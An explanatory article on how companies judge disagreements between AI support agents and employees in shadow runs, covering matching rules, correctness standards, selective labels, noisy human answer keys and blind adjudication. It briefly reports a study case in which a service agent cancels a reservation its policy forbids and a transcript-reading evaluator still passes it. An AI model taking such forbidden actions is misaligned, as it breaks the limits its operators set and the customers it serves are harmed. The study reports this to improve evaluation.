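# Adjudicating disagreements between AI agents and human workers

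## What is being compared, and what would make one decision right?

Businesses now use "AI agent" to mean software built on a language model that can read a customer's message, look up records, apply a written policy and take actions such as paying a refund. Before letting an agent act on tickets, claims or reviews, a company often does a shadow run, in which the agent and employees decide the same real cases but only the employees' decisions take effect. A case is called disputed if the two decisions differ materially and agreed if they are the same. The agreement rate is the share of all cases that are agreed.

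If an AI agent and employees agree on 92% of decisions, that rate does not show who was right in the other 8%, or whether the 92% were right, since both can make the same mistake. Accuracy is scored against an answer key, the set of decisions that count as correct. Employees make mistakes too, so if their decisions are used as the answer key, a mismatch does not show who made the error. An adjudicator is a third party who decides which of two differing decisions, if either, was right.

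Much of the careful research on such comparisons comes from medicine, the criminal courts and legal document review, so it applies to refunds and insurance claims only by analogy.

### One ticket through a shadow run

In an invented support ticket, a customer tells an online shop that a coffee grinder delivered 33 days ago keeps cutting out, and asks for the $120 back. The shop's written rule allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery. After that, a faulty item goes to repair under warranty.

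The help-desk system opens a ticket, attaches the order, the delivery date and the customer's history, and sends the agent a copy. The agent classes the message as a refund request, retrieves the rule, counts 33 days and decides to refuse the refund and offer a repair, giving the reason "outside the refund window". In live use the agent would then email the customer, but in the shadow run a block on outgoing messages and payments prevents this. The decision is logged with the time, the agent's version and the records the agent had read.

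An hour later an employee opens the same ticket and sees none of this. The employee remembers a notice in the team's chat about a batch of these grinders with bad motors, and approves the full $120 with the reason "faulty item". The customer gets the money. Overnight a script matches the two decisions by ticket number, finds one "refuse" and one "approve", and logs a disputed case.

Medicine calls the same arrangement a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* uses "silent" for tests in the intended clinical setting that don't affect patient care or the institution's operations. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Two features of the *STEP* definition also matter for refunds. The system is frozen, so nobody tunes it halfway through and then averages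 two different agents into one score, and staff cannot see its output.

Commercial products do not always meet that last condition. Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode*, a help page for customer-support software, describes an agent that drafts a reply to each incoming email and posts it on the ticket as a private note, which the customer does not see. This is a reasonable way to try out drafts, but a poor way to get two independent decisions, because the employee can read the draft before answering and copy it into the reply.

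Seeing a recommendation may make people more likely to agree with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of a risk score for bail decisions at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge agreed with the score's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). Bail is very different from customer support, but a similar effect on support staff would inflate the agreement rate. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI tool at the clinic operator Penda Health, had a cleaner comparison group, because the tool logged its responses in the background of each visit without showing clinicians any alerts.

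Even a properly hidden agent does not face quite the same task as the employee. It cannot ask the customer for a video of the fault, and if the employee asks for one, it arrives after the agent has decided. The log therefore needs the time of each decision and the records available at that time, so that a reviewer can later tell whether a decision was bad or was only made before more information arrived. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists missing data and employees' hidden correction work among the things a shadow run reveals. If a clerk fixes wrong delivery dates before deciding, a step that appears in no procedure, an agent that reads the unfixed dates will look worse than it is.

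### When do two decisions count as the same?

The grinder decisions differ however they are compared, but many pairs are harder to classify. Both sides might approve, but the employee pays $120 while the agent would pay $105 after deducting shipping. Both might refuse, the employee because the window has closed and the agent because it wrongly classed the grinder as a final-sale item. Whether these are disputed cases depends on a matching rule, which can require the same outcome, the same amount, the same reason, or all three. Somebody should write down the rule before the run starts.

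Every condition added to the rule can only take cases out of the agreed pile. Here is what that might look like for 1,000 invented tickets:

| What has to match | Agreed cases | Disputed cases | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 920 | 80 | 92.0% |
| Outcome and amount | 875 | 125 | 87.5% |
| Outcome, amount and reason | 745 | 255 | 74.5% |

The agent is the same in every row, so a vendor and a sceptic can each quote the agreement rate that suits them. An agreement rate means very little without its matching rule.

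Requiring the same reason can greatly reduce the number of cases that count as agreement. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with clinicians on whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out something important. In 8,725 pairs of judgements, both sides rated the answer incomplete. Their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of those pairs, overlapped in part in 45.2%, and had nothing in common in 30.2%. If agreement requires a full match on reasons, about three quarters of these pairs become disputes. These percentages will not carry over to refunds. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three language models tested, also judged whether the reasons matched. All three models were at best slightly better than chance at spotting incomplete answers, which makes accidental agreement more likely than it would be with a competent refund agent.

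How strict the comparison should be depends on what the decision leads to. A reason matters if it goes into the email to the customer or will decide the next case. The agent that refused the grinder as a final-sale item reached the right result under the rule by luck, and it will wrongly refuse the next grinder even if the customer returns it on day five. One workable compromise is to compute the headline rate on outcome and amount, with a small tolerance so that a 50-cent rounding difference does not go to an adjudicator, and to count mismatched reasons separately.

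An agent may also decline to decide. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, an engineering post from an expense-management company, describes an agent that can output "approve", "reject" or "needs review". Counting "needs review" as a disagreement penalises the agent for caution, but dropping those cases makes the agent look better than it is, because they are probably the hard ones. They belong in a separate figure next to the agreement rate.

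### Four standards of correctness

So should the shop have refunded the grinder? That depends on the standard, and there are at least four in use.

The agent was right by the written rule, because thirty-three is more than thirty and the rule contains no exception for known faults. This standard is easy to apply and defend. Ramp chose something close to it for its expense agent, after noticing that finance teams often approve reasonable expenses that are not quite within policy. Its staff built reference sets that defined the correct decision solely from information inside the system. That keeps the agent from picking up the leniency of the people it works alongside. But it also excludes anything an employee knew from outside the system, such as the chat notice about bad motors, and Ramp's post does not discuss this drawback.

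Expert judgement gives the opposite answer. A senior refunds specialist reads the whole file, including the chat notice, and approves the refund because the customer is three days late, the fault is a known one, and a repair with shipping both ways would cost nearly as much as the grinder. The weakness of this standard is that a different specialist might refuse. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, faced this problem with a set of insurance-claims decisions that had no existing answer key. Building one would have meant asking experts what they would choose in each problem, which is costly, and the key would have depended on which experts were asked. Helzner concluded that the study could not produce a credible key under realistic conditions.

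The decision can also be judged by its later outcome. The grinder comes back to the warehouse, and a technician finds a sound motor and a small stone jammed in the burrs. The shop has paid $120 for a grinder that needed a minute's cleaning, so the refusal looks right after all, unless the shop cares more about what the customer spends over the following year. An outcome standard requires someone to choose which outcome counts and then wait for it.

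The remaining standard is whether a decision was sound given what was known at the time. Neither side knew about the stone. Approving was a sensible bet given the complaint and the chat notice, and refusing was a sensible bet given only the ticket and the rule, so both decisions were sound. Helzner gives the principle behind this standard: a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the outcome also depends on how the uncertainty resolves, which the decider does not control. Helzner proposes dropping the answer key and testing whether a decider's choices are consistent with one another, meaning that they respond to probabilities and stakes as a stated theory requires. This test is useful for assessing a long series of decisions, but it cannot settle who was right in a single case such as the grinder.

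The standards also give different verdicts outside invented examples. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 simulated airline and retail service conversations. In one of them, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancels it. A comparison with the correct final state of the database fails the episode, but a language model that reads the transcript, which ends politely, passes it. The two methods agreed in only 56.2% of all the conversations. The transcript reader repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, so it was consistently measuring something different from the database check.

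Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations on three separate questions. After settling their differences, they judged that the agent had dealt with the request correctly in 68 conversations, complied with the policy in 83, and been right to change the data or leave it alone in 67. The agents' measured accuracy therefore depends on which question is used.

A company has to choose its standard for a right decision before anyone adjudicates, or each side will argue for the standard that favours it. For routine tickets, the most workable standard is probably the written rule where it gives a single answer, and expert judgement based on the information available at the time where it does not. Many people instinctively feel that the outcome should overrule both.

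### Why the outcome often cannot settle the dispute

When a claim is refused, no one finds out what approving it would have led to. If the employee had refused the refund, the grinder would have stayed in the customer's kitchen, and no technician would have found the stone.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as an example. Researchers can observe whether defendants return to court only if a judge releases them, so the data cover only people whom judges chose to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that banks similarly never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Of the published examples here, loan refusals are the closest parallel to a refused refund.

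Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out how this affects a comparison between a human and an algorithm. They define a correct bail decision by whether the arrested person would miss court or be involved in new crime if released without cash bail. Researchers can eventually observe this when the score recommends cash bail and the judge releases the person anyway, but never when the score recommends release and the judge imposes cash bail. The score and the judge disagreed in more than a quarter of the cases. For the score acting alone, the researchers could therefore calculate only lower and upper bounds on how its errors compare with the judge's, and the gap between them tends to narrow as the two agree more often.

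The same arithmetic works on refunds. For the same 1,000 invented tickets, matched on outcome, an approval counts as mistaken if the returned item turns out to have nothing wrong with it.

- Agent and employee both approved 640 tickets, and 32 of those approvals were mistaken.
- Only the employee approved another 20, of which 5 were mistaken. The employees' rate of mistaken approvals is 37 out of 660, or 5.6%.
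- Only the agent approved another 60. Nobody will ever inspect those items, because the employee refused and the customers kept them.
- Both refused the remaining 280.

If $x$ is the unknown number of mistakes among the 60, the agent's rate is

$$\frac{32 + x}{700}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 60,$$

which runs from 4.6% to 13.1%. The agent may be somewhat better than the employees or more than twice as bad, and no amount of waiting will narrow the range. Mistaken refusals are harder still to count, because the 280 tickets that both sides refused are dark as well.

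Bounds of this kind are sometimes narrow enough to support a conclusion. Using interim data from the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the risk score alone did worse than the judge, in particular by recommending cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. But they had a randomised trial in which the judge saw the score in some cases and not in others, and they used both groups to tighten the range. A shadow run has only the cases where the score is not shown. They also concede that whether a decision was correct may depend on what would have happened under both options, while their method looks at only one. The grinder case has this problem too. The shop knows that approval cost it $120 for a stone, but not whether a refusal would have led to a disputed card payment and a lost customer.

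Approved tickets that look similar can fill the gap only if they really are similar to the refused ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the human decider may have seen information beyond the records the algorithm had. When an employee refuses a refund because the customer sounded evasive on the phone, that ticket differs from the approved ones in a way the data doesn't record.

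Outcomes are far more useful when they can be observed regardless of what anyone decides. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow run beside a rental-assistance programme. A model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness while the existing process still chose whom to help, and within a year 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. The list overlapped little with the people the existing process was targeting, so the model had found people in real danger whom the programme was mostly not reaching. This does not establish that help with the rent would have kept them housed, which the team planned to test in a randomised trial.

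When an outcome can never be observed, someone has to estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of forecasts of neurological recovery, uses standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain. For patients whose treatment left the outcome unobserved, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect. An adjudicator reviewing a refused refund must estimate what would have happened if it had been granted, much as those experts do.

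Knowing the outcome distorts how people see a decision, and psychologists distinguish two such effects. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning the result, how well one could have predicted it. Outcome bias is the tendency to let the result influence one's judgement of how good the decision was.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors six written cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read an ending in which the patient recovers, others an ending in which the clot was there. Everything before the ending was identical. Across the six cases the trainees averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 6 is a pass. The average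 trainee passed or failed on luck.

Knowing about the problem does not seem to prevent it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a classic 1988 experiment, this time with 692 people. Each participant read about a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the physician's decision to operate at 1.81 on average if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. A gap remained even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Both experiments used medical cases rather than anything like a refund. Still, an adjudicator who reads about the stone first will probably find it harder to see why anyone approved.

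### The possible verdicts

"Agent right" and "employee right" are too few boxes for all this. Seven verdicts cover most of what an adjudicator will meet:

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent wrong | The agent reads a delivery date of 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April and refuses a refund on day 10. The employee approves it. |
| Employee wrong | The employee refunds a gift card. The rule excludes gift cards without exception, and the agent refuses. |
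| Both wrong | The shop charged a customer twice for one lamp. The employee refunds both charges and the agent refunds neither. |
| Both acceptable | A vase arrives broken, and the rule leaves the choice between refund and replacement to staff. The employee refunds, the agent replaces. |
| Different information | The employee approves the grinder refund after seeing the chat notice about bad motors. The agent had no access to the chat. |
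| Ambiguous rule | The rule allows refunds "within 30 days" and gives no starting point. A customer writes 32 days after ordering and 27 after delivery. The agent counts from the order, the employee from delivery. |
| Recording error | The employee refuses a refund by email but clicks "approved" when closing the ticket. The agent refused too. |

In the table, an "ambiguous rule" means a written procedure that competent readers can apply to the same case and get different results.

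Checking for recording errors first saves work, because finding one can end the dispute. In a live-use example from Ramp's post, someone had submitted a golf receipt under the wrong transaction. The agent returned "needs review" and explained why, which was better than approving or rejecting. The adjudicator can then check what information each side had and whether the rule gives a single answer. It makes sense to ask who made a mistake only after these checks.

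The agent and the employee almost never see exactly the same things, so a generous adjudicator could excuse nearly any decision by citing "different information." A sensible test is whether the extra information would have changed the decision. In the grinder case it did, because without the chat notice, the specialist who approved the refund would have seen an ordinary complaint three days past the deadline and sent the grinder to repair.

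## Why is the employee's decision a poor answer key?

Marking the agent right whenever it matches the employee and wrong whenever it doesn't produces a score that depends on the employees' mistakes as much as on the agent's. It is still the easiest way to score a shadow run, because the employees' decisions are already on file and adjudication takes up the time of people who know the rules well.

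### What the agreement rate measures

Suppose every ticket has two possible outcomes, refund or no refund, and only one is right. The agent is right with probability $a$ and the employee with probability $h$. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the agent is no more likely to get a ticket wrong when the employee does.

The two decisions match when both are right, which has probability $ah$, and when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)(1-h)$. With only two outcomes, two wrong decisions must be the same decision. Hence

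$$\text{agreement rate} = ah + (1-a)(1-h).$$

If the agent is right 95% of the time and the employees 90%, then 1,000 tickets divide like this on average:

- Both are right on 855.
- Only the agent is right on 95.
- Only the employee is right on 45.
- Both are wrong on 5.

The agent and the employees agree on 86% of tickets. A manager who uses the employees' decisions as the answer key will conclude that the agent is wrong 14% of the time, but its real error rate is 5%, half the employees' 10%. Even a perfect agent would score only 90%, because it would disagree with the employees on every ticket they got wrong.

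The closer the employees come to guessing, the less the score depends on how good the agent is. If they tossed a coin for each refund, every agent would agree with them half the time.

Swapping $a$ and $h$ in the formula leaves the result unchanged, so very different pairs of deciders can produce the same 86%:

| Agent's accuracy | Employees' accuracy | Agreement rate | Disputed cases in which the agent is right |
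|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 68% |
| 92.4% | 92.4% | 86% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 32% |
| 86% | 100% | 86% | 0% |

A company that knows only its agreement rate cannot tell which row of the table describes it. When decisions also include an amount, the agent and the employee can both be wrong and still disagree, which lowers the agreement rate further.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same problem with medical tests. It reserves the word "accuracy" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. According to FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a manufacturer that compares a new test with anything else cannot directly estimate how often the test is correct, and should report agreement instead.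 Where no reference standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, independently of the new test's results. The guidance is nonbinding and covers diagnostic tests rather than refunds, but its terms are useful here. The 86% in the shadow run above is the rate of agreement with employees, not accuracy.

### Shared mistakes raise the score

The agent's mistakes are usually not independent of the employees' mistakes, although it is convenient to assume they are. Some tickets are hard for everybody, and an agent trained on the employees' past decisions will have picked up some of their mistakes.

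Let $s$ be the share of tickets that both sides get wrong. At least one side is right on the remaining $1-s$, so both are right on $a + h - (1 - s)$. Adding the tickets on which both are wrong gives

$$\text{agreement rate} = a + h - 1 + 2s.$$

With both accuracies held fixed, each extra percentage point of shared mistakes adds two points to the agreement rate. Here are three invented agents, all working beside employees who are right 90% of the time:

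| Agent | Accuracy | Tickets both get wrong | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Makes its own, independent mistakes | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Has learned most of the employees' mistakes | 88% | 8% | 94% |

A company that chose by agreement rate would pick the worst of the three agents. In every hundred tickets, the agent that is 88% accurate repeats eight of the employees' ten mistakes and adds four of its own, yet it has a higher agreement rate than an agent that is never wrong. A developer who keeps adjusting an agent to raise its agreement rate will gradually make it more like the one in the bottom row.

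An agent may share people's weaknesses, and so make the same mistakes, even if it has never seen the company's files. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared language models with experts on disability assessments for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models scored higher than the experts on a measure of intellectual humility (41.4 against 29.0 on average), but this did not make their decisions about long-term assistance more consistent with their own ratings of how well the person functioned. The experts' decisions were also inconsistent with their ratings.

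When several AI systems contradict an answer key in the same way, either the key or all of the systems may be wrong. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), which tests fast decision models for use inside AI agents, checked its own key by having another language model re-label 360 cases without seeing the key or the tested models' answers. This judge agreed with the key on 90.0% of the cases that both tested models got right according to the key, but on only 12.7% of those that both got wrong. The gap suggests that the key is at fault, but the judge's labels also depended on its instructions. Changing these from a strict to a lenient reading flipped its labels for 28.1% of the supposed double errors that it judged again. The paper also warns that the judge may share preferences with one of the tested models.

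### Lenient approvers at Ramp

Ramp's expense agent is the clearest published business example of this problem. Finance teams approve or reject expenses all day, but their decisions were often too lenient to use as correct answers for training or testing. Ramp attributes some of this leniency to affinity bias, the tendency to go easier on people one likes or identifies with. In its post, Ramp also warns other developers that users can be "wrong, lazy, or both".

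Leniency is worse for an answer key than scattered mistakes, because it always pushes the score in the same direction. Suppose 900 of 1,000 expenses comply with the policy and 100 break it slightly. The approvers pass all 900 compliant expenses and 80 of the violations. An agent that applies the policy exactly will reject all 100 violations, disagree with the approvers 80 times and score 92%. An agent that approves everything without reading it will disagree only 20 times and score 98%.

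Ramp builds reviewed reference sets, which it calls "golden datasets", and treats each error a user flags as a candidate for a new test case. These precautions matter because the agent now handles more than 65% of approvals at Ramp itself, so a lenient habit would quickly affect many approvals. The post is Ramp's account of its own product and does not include how often approvers were lenient or how much the reviewed sets changed the agent's score. It is good evidence that the problem occurs but provides none about its size elsewhere.

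### How far employees differ from one another

Leniency is a bias, an average error in one direction. Employees' decisions also differ from one another in no particular direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Olivier Sibony call this noise. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines it as unwanted variability in professional judgements. A company can measure it with a noise audit, in which it has many employees independently decide the same case and compares their answers.

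Kahneman and Sibony wrote the book *Noise* with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and its best-known audit took place at an insurance company. Kahneman told Contagious, a marketing publication, that a large number of underwriters put dollar values on the same highly realistic cases. According to strategy+business' review of the book, *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims. If the claims were refund tickets, a 43% difference would be roughly that between one employee paying $785 and another paying $1,215, measured against the average of the two. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect between experts, and the median answer was 10%.

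These figures come from one unnamed insurer and concern amounts, so we can't tell from them how often two support employees would disagree on whether to give a refund at all. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly about a similar result at an investment firm, which gave its analysts the same accounts of the same company and found that any two valuations differed by 44% on average.

In a shadow run, these differences make the answer key depend on which employee opened the ticket. One employee may be more generous than the rest overall, while another may be strict about late returns but relaxed about missing receipts. The same person may also decide differently on a Friday afternoon than on a Monday. An agent that treats similar cases the same way cannot match all of these decisions. If employees split 60/40 on a type of ticket and the agent always decides it the same way, the agent will score either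 60% or 40% on those tickets, regardless of the right answer.

Language models seem to agree with one another more than people do on some questions. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal interpretation, found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across different model families and prompts. Models can still agree on a wrong answer.

The agreement rate therefore needs a human baseline. If two employees are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on only 82% of tickets, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The 95% agent from the first example agrees with each of them 86% of the time, more often than they agree with each other. A company can get this baseline cheaply by giving a random sample of tickets to a second employee who cannot see the first decision. But the baseline only measures how much employees differ. If everyone on the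 team is lenient in the same way, as approvers often were in Ramp's account, they will agree even when they are wrong.

### Disability judges

The largest body of evidence on inconsistent decision-makers comes from US disability benefits. When the Social Security Administration (SSA) turns down a claim, the claimant can eventually ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who allows or denies the claim. The judges are experienced lawyers working under detailed rules. Their decisions resemble insurance claim decisions more than bail decisions do, but they are still very different from the decisions made at a help desk.

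*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 1978 study linked wide disparities between these judges to subjective factors, and that the disparities persist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured them in *Social Security Disability* (2017). It analysed about 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015, using a statistical model to hold constant factors such as the claimant's age and impairment and the hearing office. For a typical claim, it estimated that a judge near the strict end of the range would allow benefits 42% of the time and a judge near the generous end 88%.

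Stronger claims probably don't explain much of that gap, because SSA's policy is to assign the cases GAO analysed to judges at random. If the strict judge and the generous judge decided the same pile of typical claims, they would disagree on at least 46% of them. If every claim had a single right answer, one of the two would be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate would be at least 23%. An agent that allowed every claim in the pile would score 42% against the strict judge's decisions and 88% against the generous judge's.

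Judges' allowance rates still vary widely. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023. On average they allowed 57% of the claims they decided, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. In one hearing office, one judge allowed 91% and another allowed 21%.

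Neither report establishes which decisions were wrong, and GAO said it did not try to. The SSA Office of the Inspector General examined the 24 judges with the most extreme rates and cautions that a very high or low rate does not by itself indicate error. SSA's Appeals Council reviews judges' decisions, and the Inspector General points out that in more than 70% of the decisions the council considered from most of the 24, it found no reason to overturn the judge.

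The Council's figure, which SSA calls the "agree rate", is less reassuring than it sounds. It covers only cases that claimants appealed, less than a quarter of the judges' output. People who win their benefits rarely appeal, so the figure leaves out most of an overgenerous judge's mistakes. The Council also asks whether substantial evidence supports the decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion, so two opposite decisions on a close claim could both pass. A support desk that relies on complaints to find its employees' mistakes has the same problem, because customers complain about refusals but not about refunds they should not have received.

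Trained people working under detailed rules still differ widely, which Glaze and colleagues attribute to insufficient training, loosely written policy, the lack of a clear standard of quality, and shortcuts. Adjudicators under time pressure skip steps that usually make no difference but occasionally would have changed the result. SSA's appeals office found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Glaze and colleagues warn that inconsistencies in past decisions may limit how well a model trained on them can perform. Two of the chapter's authors helped build SSA's decision-support tools and so have a stake in the agency's use of AI, but here they argue for caution.

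### The case for the employee

Some decisions look like human error only because the agent lacks information the employee had. The employee in the grinder case knew about the bad motors from a chat message that the agent never received. Similarly, GAO's data didn't measure how severe a claimant's impairment was or how much work the person could still do, and a judge has to weigh both. Two claims that look identical in a database may look different to a judge who has questioned both claimants. Glaze and colleagues argue that AI needs the same level of information as people to match their accuracy. They also credit the adjudicators with thousands of decisions that handle complicated policies and medical facts skillfully.

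The employee is also accountable for the decision, unlike the agent in a shadow run. The employee's decision takes effect, the customer may write back angrily, and a manager can ask for an explanation months later. These consequences can lead the employee to check a doubtful ticket more carefully, or equally to approve the refund to avoid an argument. Accountability is therefore a reason to consider the employee's decision carefully, but it does not make the decision correct.

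The hardest cases involve unwritten rules that the whole team follows. Suppose the online shop's staff have for years given regular customers an extra week to return things, with the head of support's approval. On day 34 the agent refuses a regular customer's refund and the employee approves it. The employee has applied the policy the shop wants, but a reviewer who checks only the written rule would conclude that the agent was right and the employee too lenient.

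Ramp's approvers may sometimes have been following an unwritten rule. A finance team that approves a $52 dinner against a $50 limit may be careless, or may know that the company never meant the limit to be exact. A test set built strictly on the written policy would count the approval as a mistake either way. However, Ramp lets customers edit the written policy when they disagree with the agent, so they can add such a rule to it.

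Comparing employees helps distinguish a tacit rule from a personal habit. If nearly everyone gives regular customers the extra week, they are probably following a convention. If half of them do, the shop's practice is inconsistent, and similar cases get different decisions depending on who handles them or when. But a whole team can share a habit that the company never approved, so someone with authority over the policy has to say whether the extra week is a rule.

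### A disagreement does not prove human error

A manager who reads about insurance adjusters and disability judges and then treats every disputed case as an employee's mistake is doing no better than one who trusts the employee every time. When each ticket has two possible outcomes and one right answer, the agent is right in more than half of the disputed cases only if it is more accurate than the employees overall, whether or not the agent and the employees tend to make the same mistakes. A manager who presumes that the agent is usually right in a dispute has therefore assumed the result that the shadow run was supposed to test.

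Presuming that the agent is right in a dispute becomes less reliable as employees become more accurate. If the same agent, which is right 95% of the time, works with employees who are right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the agent's, disputes fall to about 59 per 1,000 tickets. The employee is right in roughly five out of six of them.

Even in the first example, where the agent made half as many mistakes as the employees, the employee was right in 45 of the 140 disputed cases. If a manager reprimanded the employee in all 140 without having anyone adjudicate them, almost a third of the reprimands would be for correct decisions.

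## Who should adjudicate, and what should they be shown?

To find out which of those 140 reprimands would be fair, the company needs an adjudicator who knows the refund rules at least as well as the employees and has no stake in the answer. That excludes the employee who decided the ticket. It usually also excludes the team leader, who may have taught the employee to decide that way, and the manager who chose the agent. A small company may have to borrow a senior refunds specialist from another team. An AI system could also adjudicate, but that has its own problems. The published reviews described below all relied on senior professionals.

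### A blind review, step by step

In a blind review the adjudicator does not know which decision came from the agent and which from the employee. The coffee grinder ticket would go through it like this:

1. A coordinator, who will not judge the case, copies the ticket as it stood when the agent and the employee decided. The coordinator removes the employee's name, the agent's version, the time stamps and everything that happened afterwards.
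2. The coordinator puts both decisions into the same short form, with an outcome, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. One becomes "refuse, $0, outside refund window" and the other "approve, $120, faulty item".
3. The adjudicator reads the ticket and the rule without seeing either decision, and writes down what the shop should have done and why.
4. The adjudicator then sees the two decisions, labelled A and B in an order that the software picks at random for each ticket, and chooses one of the seven verdicts, with "A wrong" and "B wrong" replacing "agent wrong" and "employee wrong".
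5. The adjudicator gives a reason in a sentence or two, citing the line of the rule or the fact in the file that settled the matter.
6. A second adjudicator does the same independently. If the two verdicts differ, the case goes to a third person or a panel.

Hiding what happened afterwards is especially important in a shadow run, because the adjudicator could otherwise tell from a $120 payment or a grateful customer email which decision was the employee's. It also keeps the adjudicator from learning about the stone in the burrs.

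When the decision is yes or no, the adjudicator's own answer in step 3 already settles the disagreement. But in a refund case, an adjudicator who would have refunded the broken vase might still accept that the rule allowed a replacement, and this emerges only when the adjudicator sees both decisions.

To test whether the chat notice made the difference, the coordinator can prepare two versions of the grinder file. The adjudicator first decides using only what the agent could see, then reads the chat notice and decides again. The notice gives a clue about who approved the refund, so the adjudicator should record both decisions before seeing A and B.

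### Hiding the source

Knowing the source of a mistake can change how people correct it, even when the mistake is obvious. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and others read that an AI grader had. The mark was always wrong, and a list next to the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark themselves.

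When the fair mark was 8, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the 5 gave final marks that were about 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. For teachers who thought an AI had proposed it, the gap was about 0.3 points (22%) larger. When the fair mark was 2, the label made no significant difference. The teachers were therefore more willing to accept an overly harsh mark from an AI than from a colleague, but no more willing to accept an overly generous one. If adjudicators of refunds behave similarly, which nobody has shown, they will let too many of the agent's unfair refusals stand.

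Labels can also bias people against AI. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when they were labeled "ChatGPT-generated", although the differences were small. A company cannot know in advance which way a label will bias its adjudicators, so removing the label is easier than correcting for its effect.

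Reviewers can sometimes tell whether an AI or a person wrote a text even when it isn't labeled. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, a reviewer who was supposed to be blind to the source read one piece of AI feedback and one piece of faculty feedback for each of five students. The reviewer correctly identified all five AI texts and four of the five faculty texts. By contrast, the nurse educators in *Can AI Write MCQs?* identified the author of an exam question only 51.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The AI's questions had been refined and screened first, and multiple-choice questions all look much the same.

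This is why step 2 uses a short form. An agent's note on the grinder might be three tidy paragraphs that quote the rule in full, while the employee's might be just "known batch, ok to refund". Anyone who had read a few of each could tell them apart. An outcome, an amount and a reason code reveal much less about who made the decision.

### Why the adjudicator should decide first

A review is not independent if the adjudicator can see what the humans decided, even if the agent's decision is hidden. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* (Onur, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. The patients had received a nerve block, an injection to numb the chest wall after heart surgery. The task was to judge from ultrasound images whether the anaesthetic had spread properly.

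Three anaesthesiologists independently labelled the pictures of 115 treated patients. A fourth, with 15 years of experience, then reviewed the pictures and the three sets of labels and decided the final labels, without seeing those from the AI systems.

The final answer matched the majority of the three experts in all 115 cases, including 45 in which one of them had dissented. If an independent judge would side with the majority in nine out of ten split cases, the chance of doing so in all 45 is $0.9^{45}$, or less than 1%. The senior expert may still have agreed with the majority on the merits every time.

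The choice of answer key affects the comparison between the experts and AI. Onur and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of a reader's accuracy on successful and on unsuccessful injections, for which guessing gives 50%. Against the senior expert's answers, the three experts scored 77–92% and the five AI systems 45–67%. When each expert's own labels were used as the answer key, the experts scored 58–72% against one another. The best AI system, Kimi K2.6, scored 55–65% against individual experts, so its gap to the experts was much smaller than the first comparison suggests. The other four systems still did poorly, at 42–54%. The researchers say their design rules out an independent comparison of accuracy between the experts and the AI.

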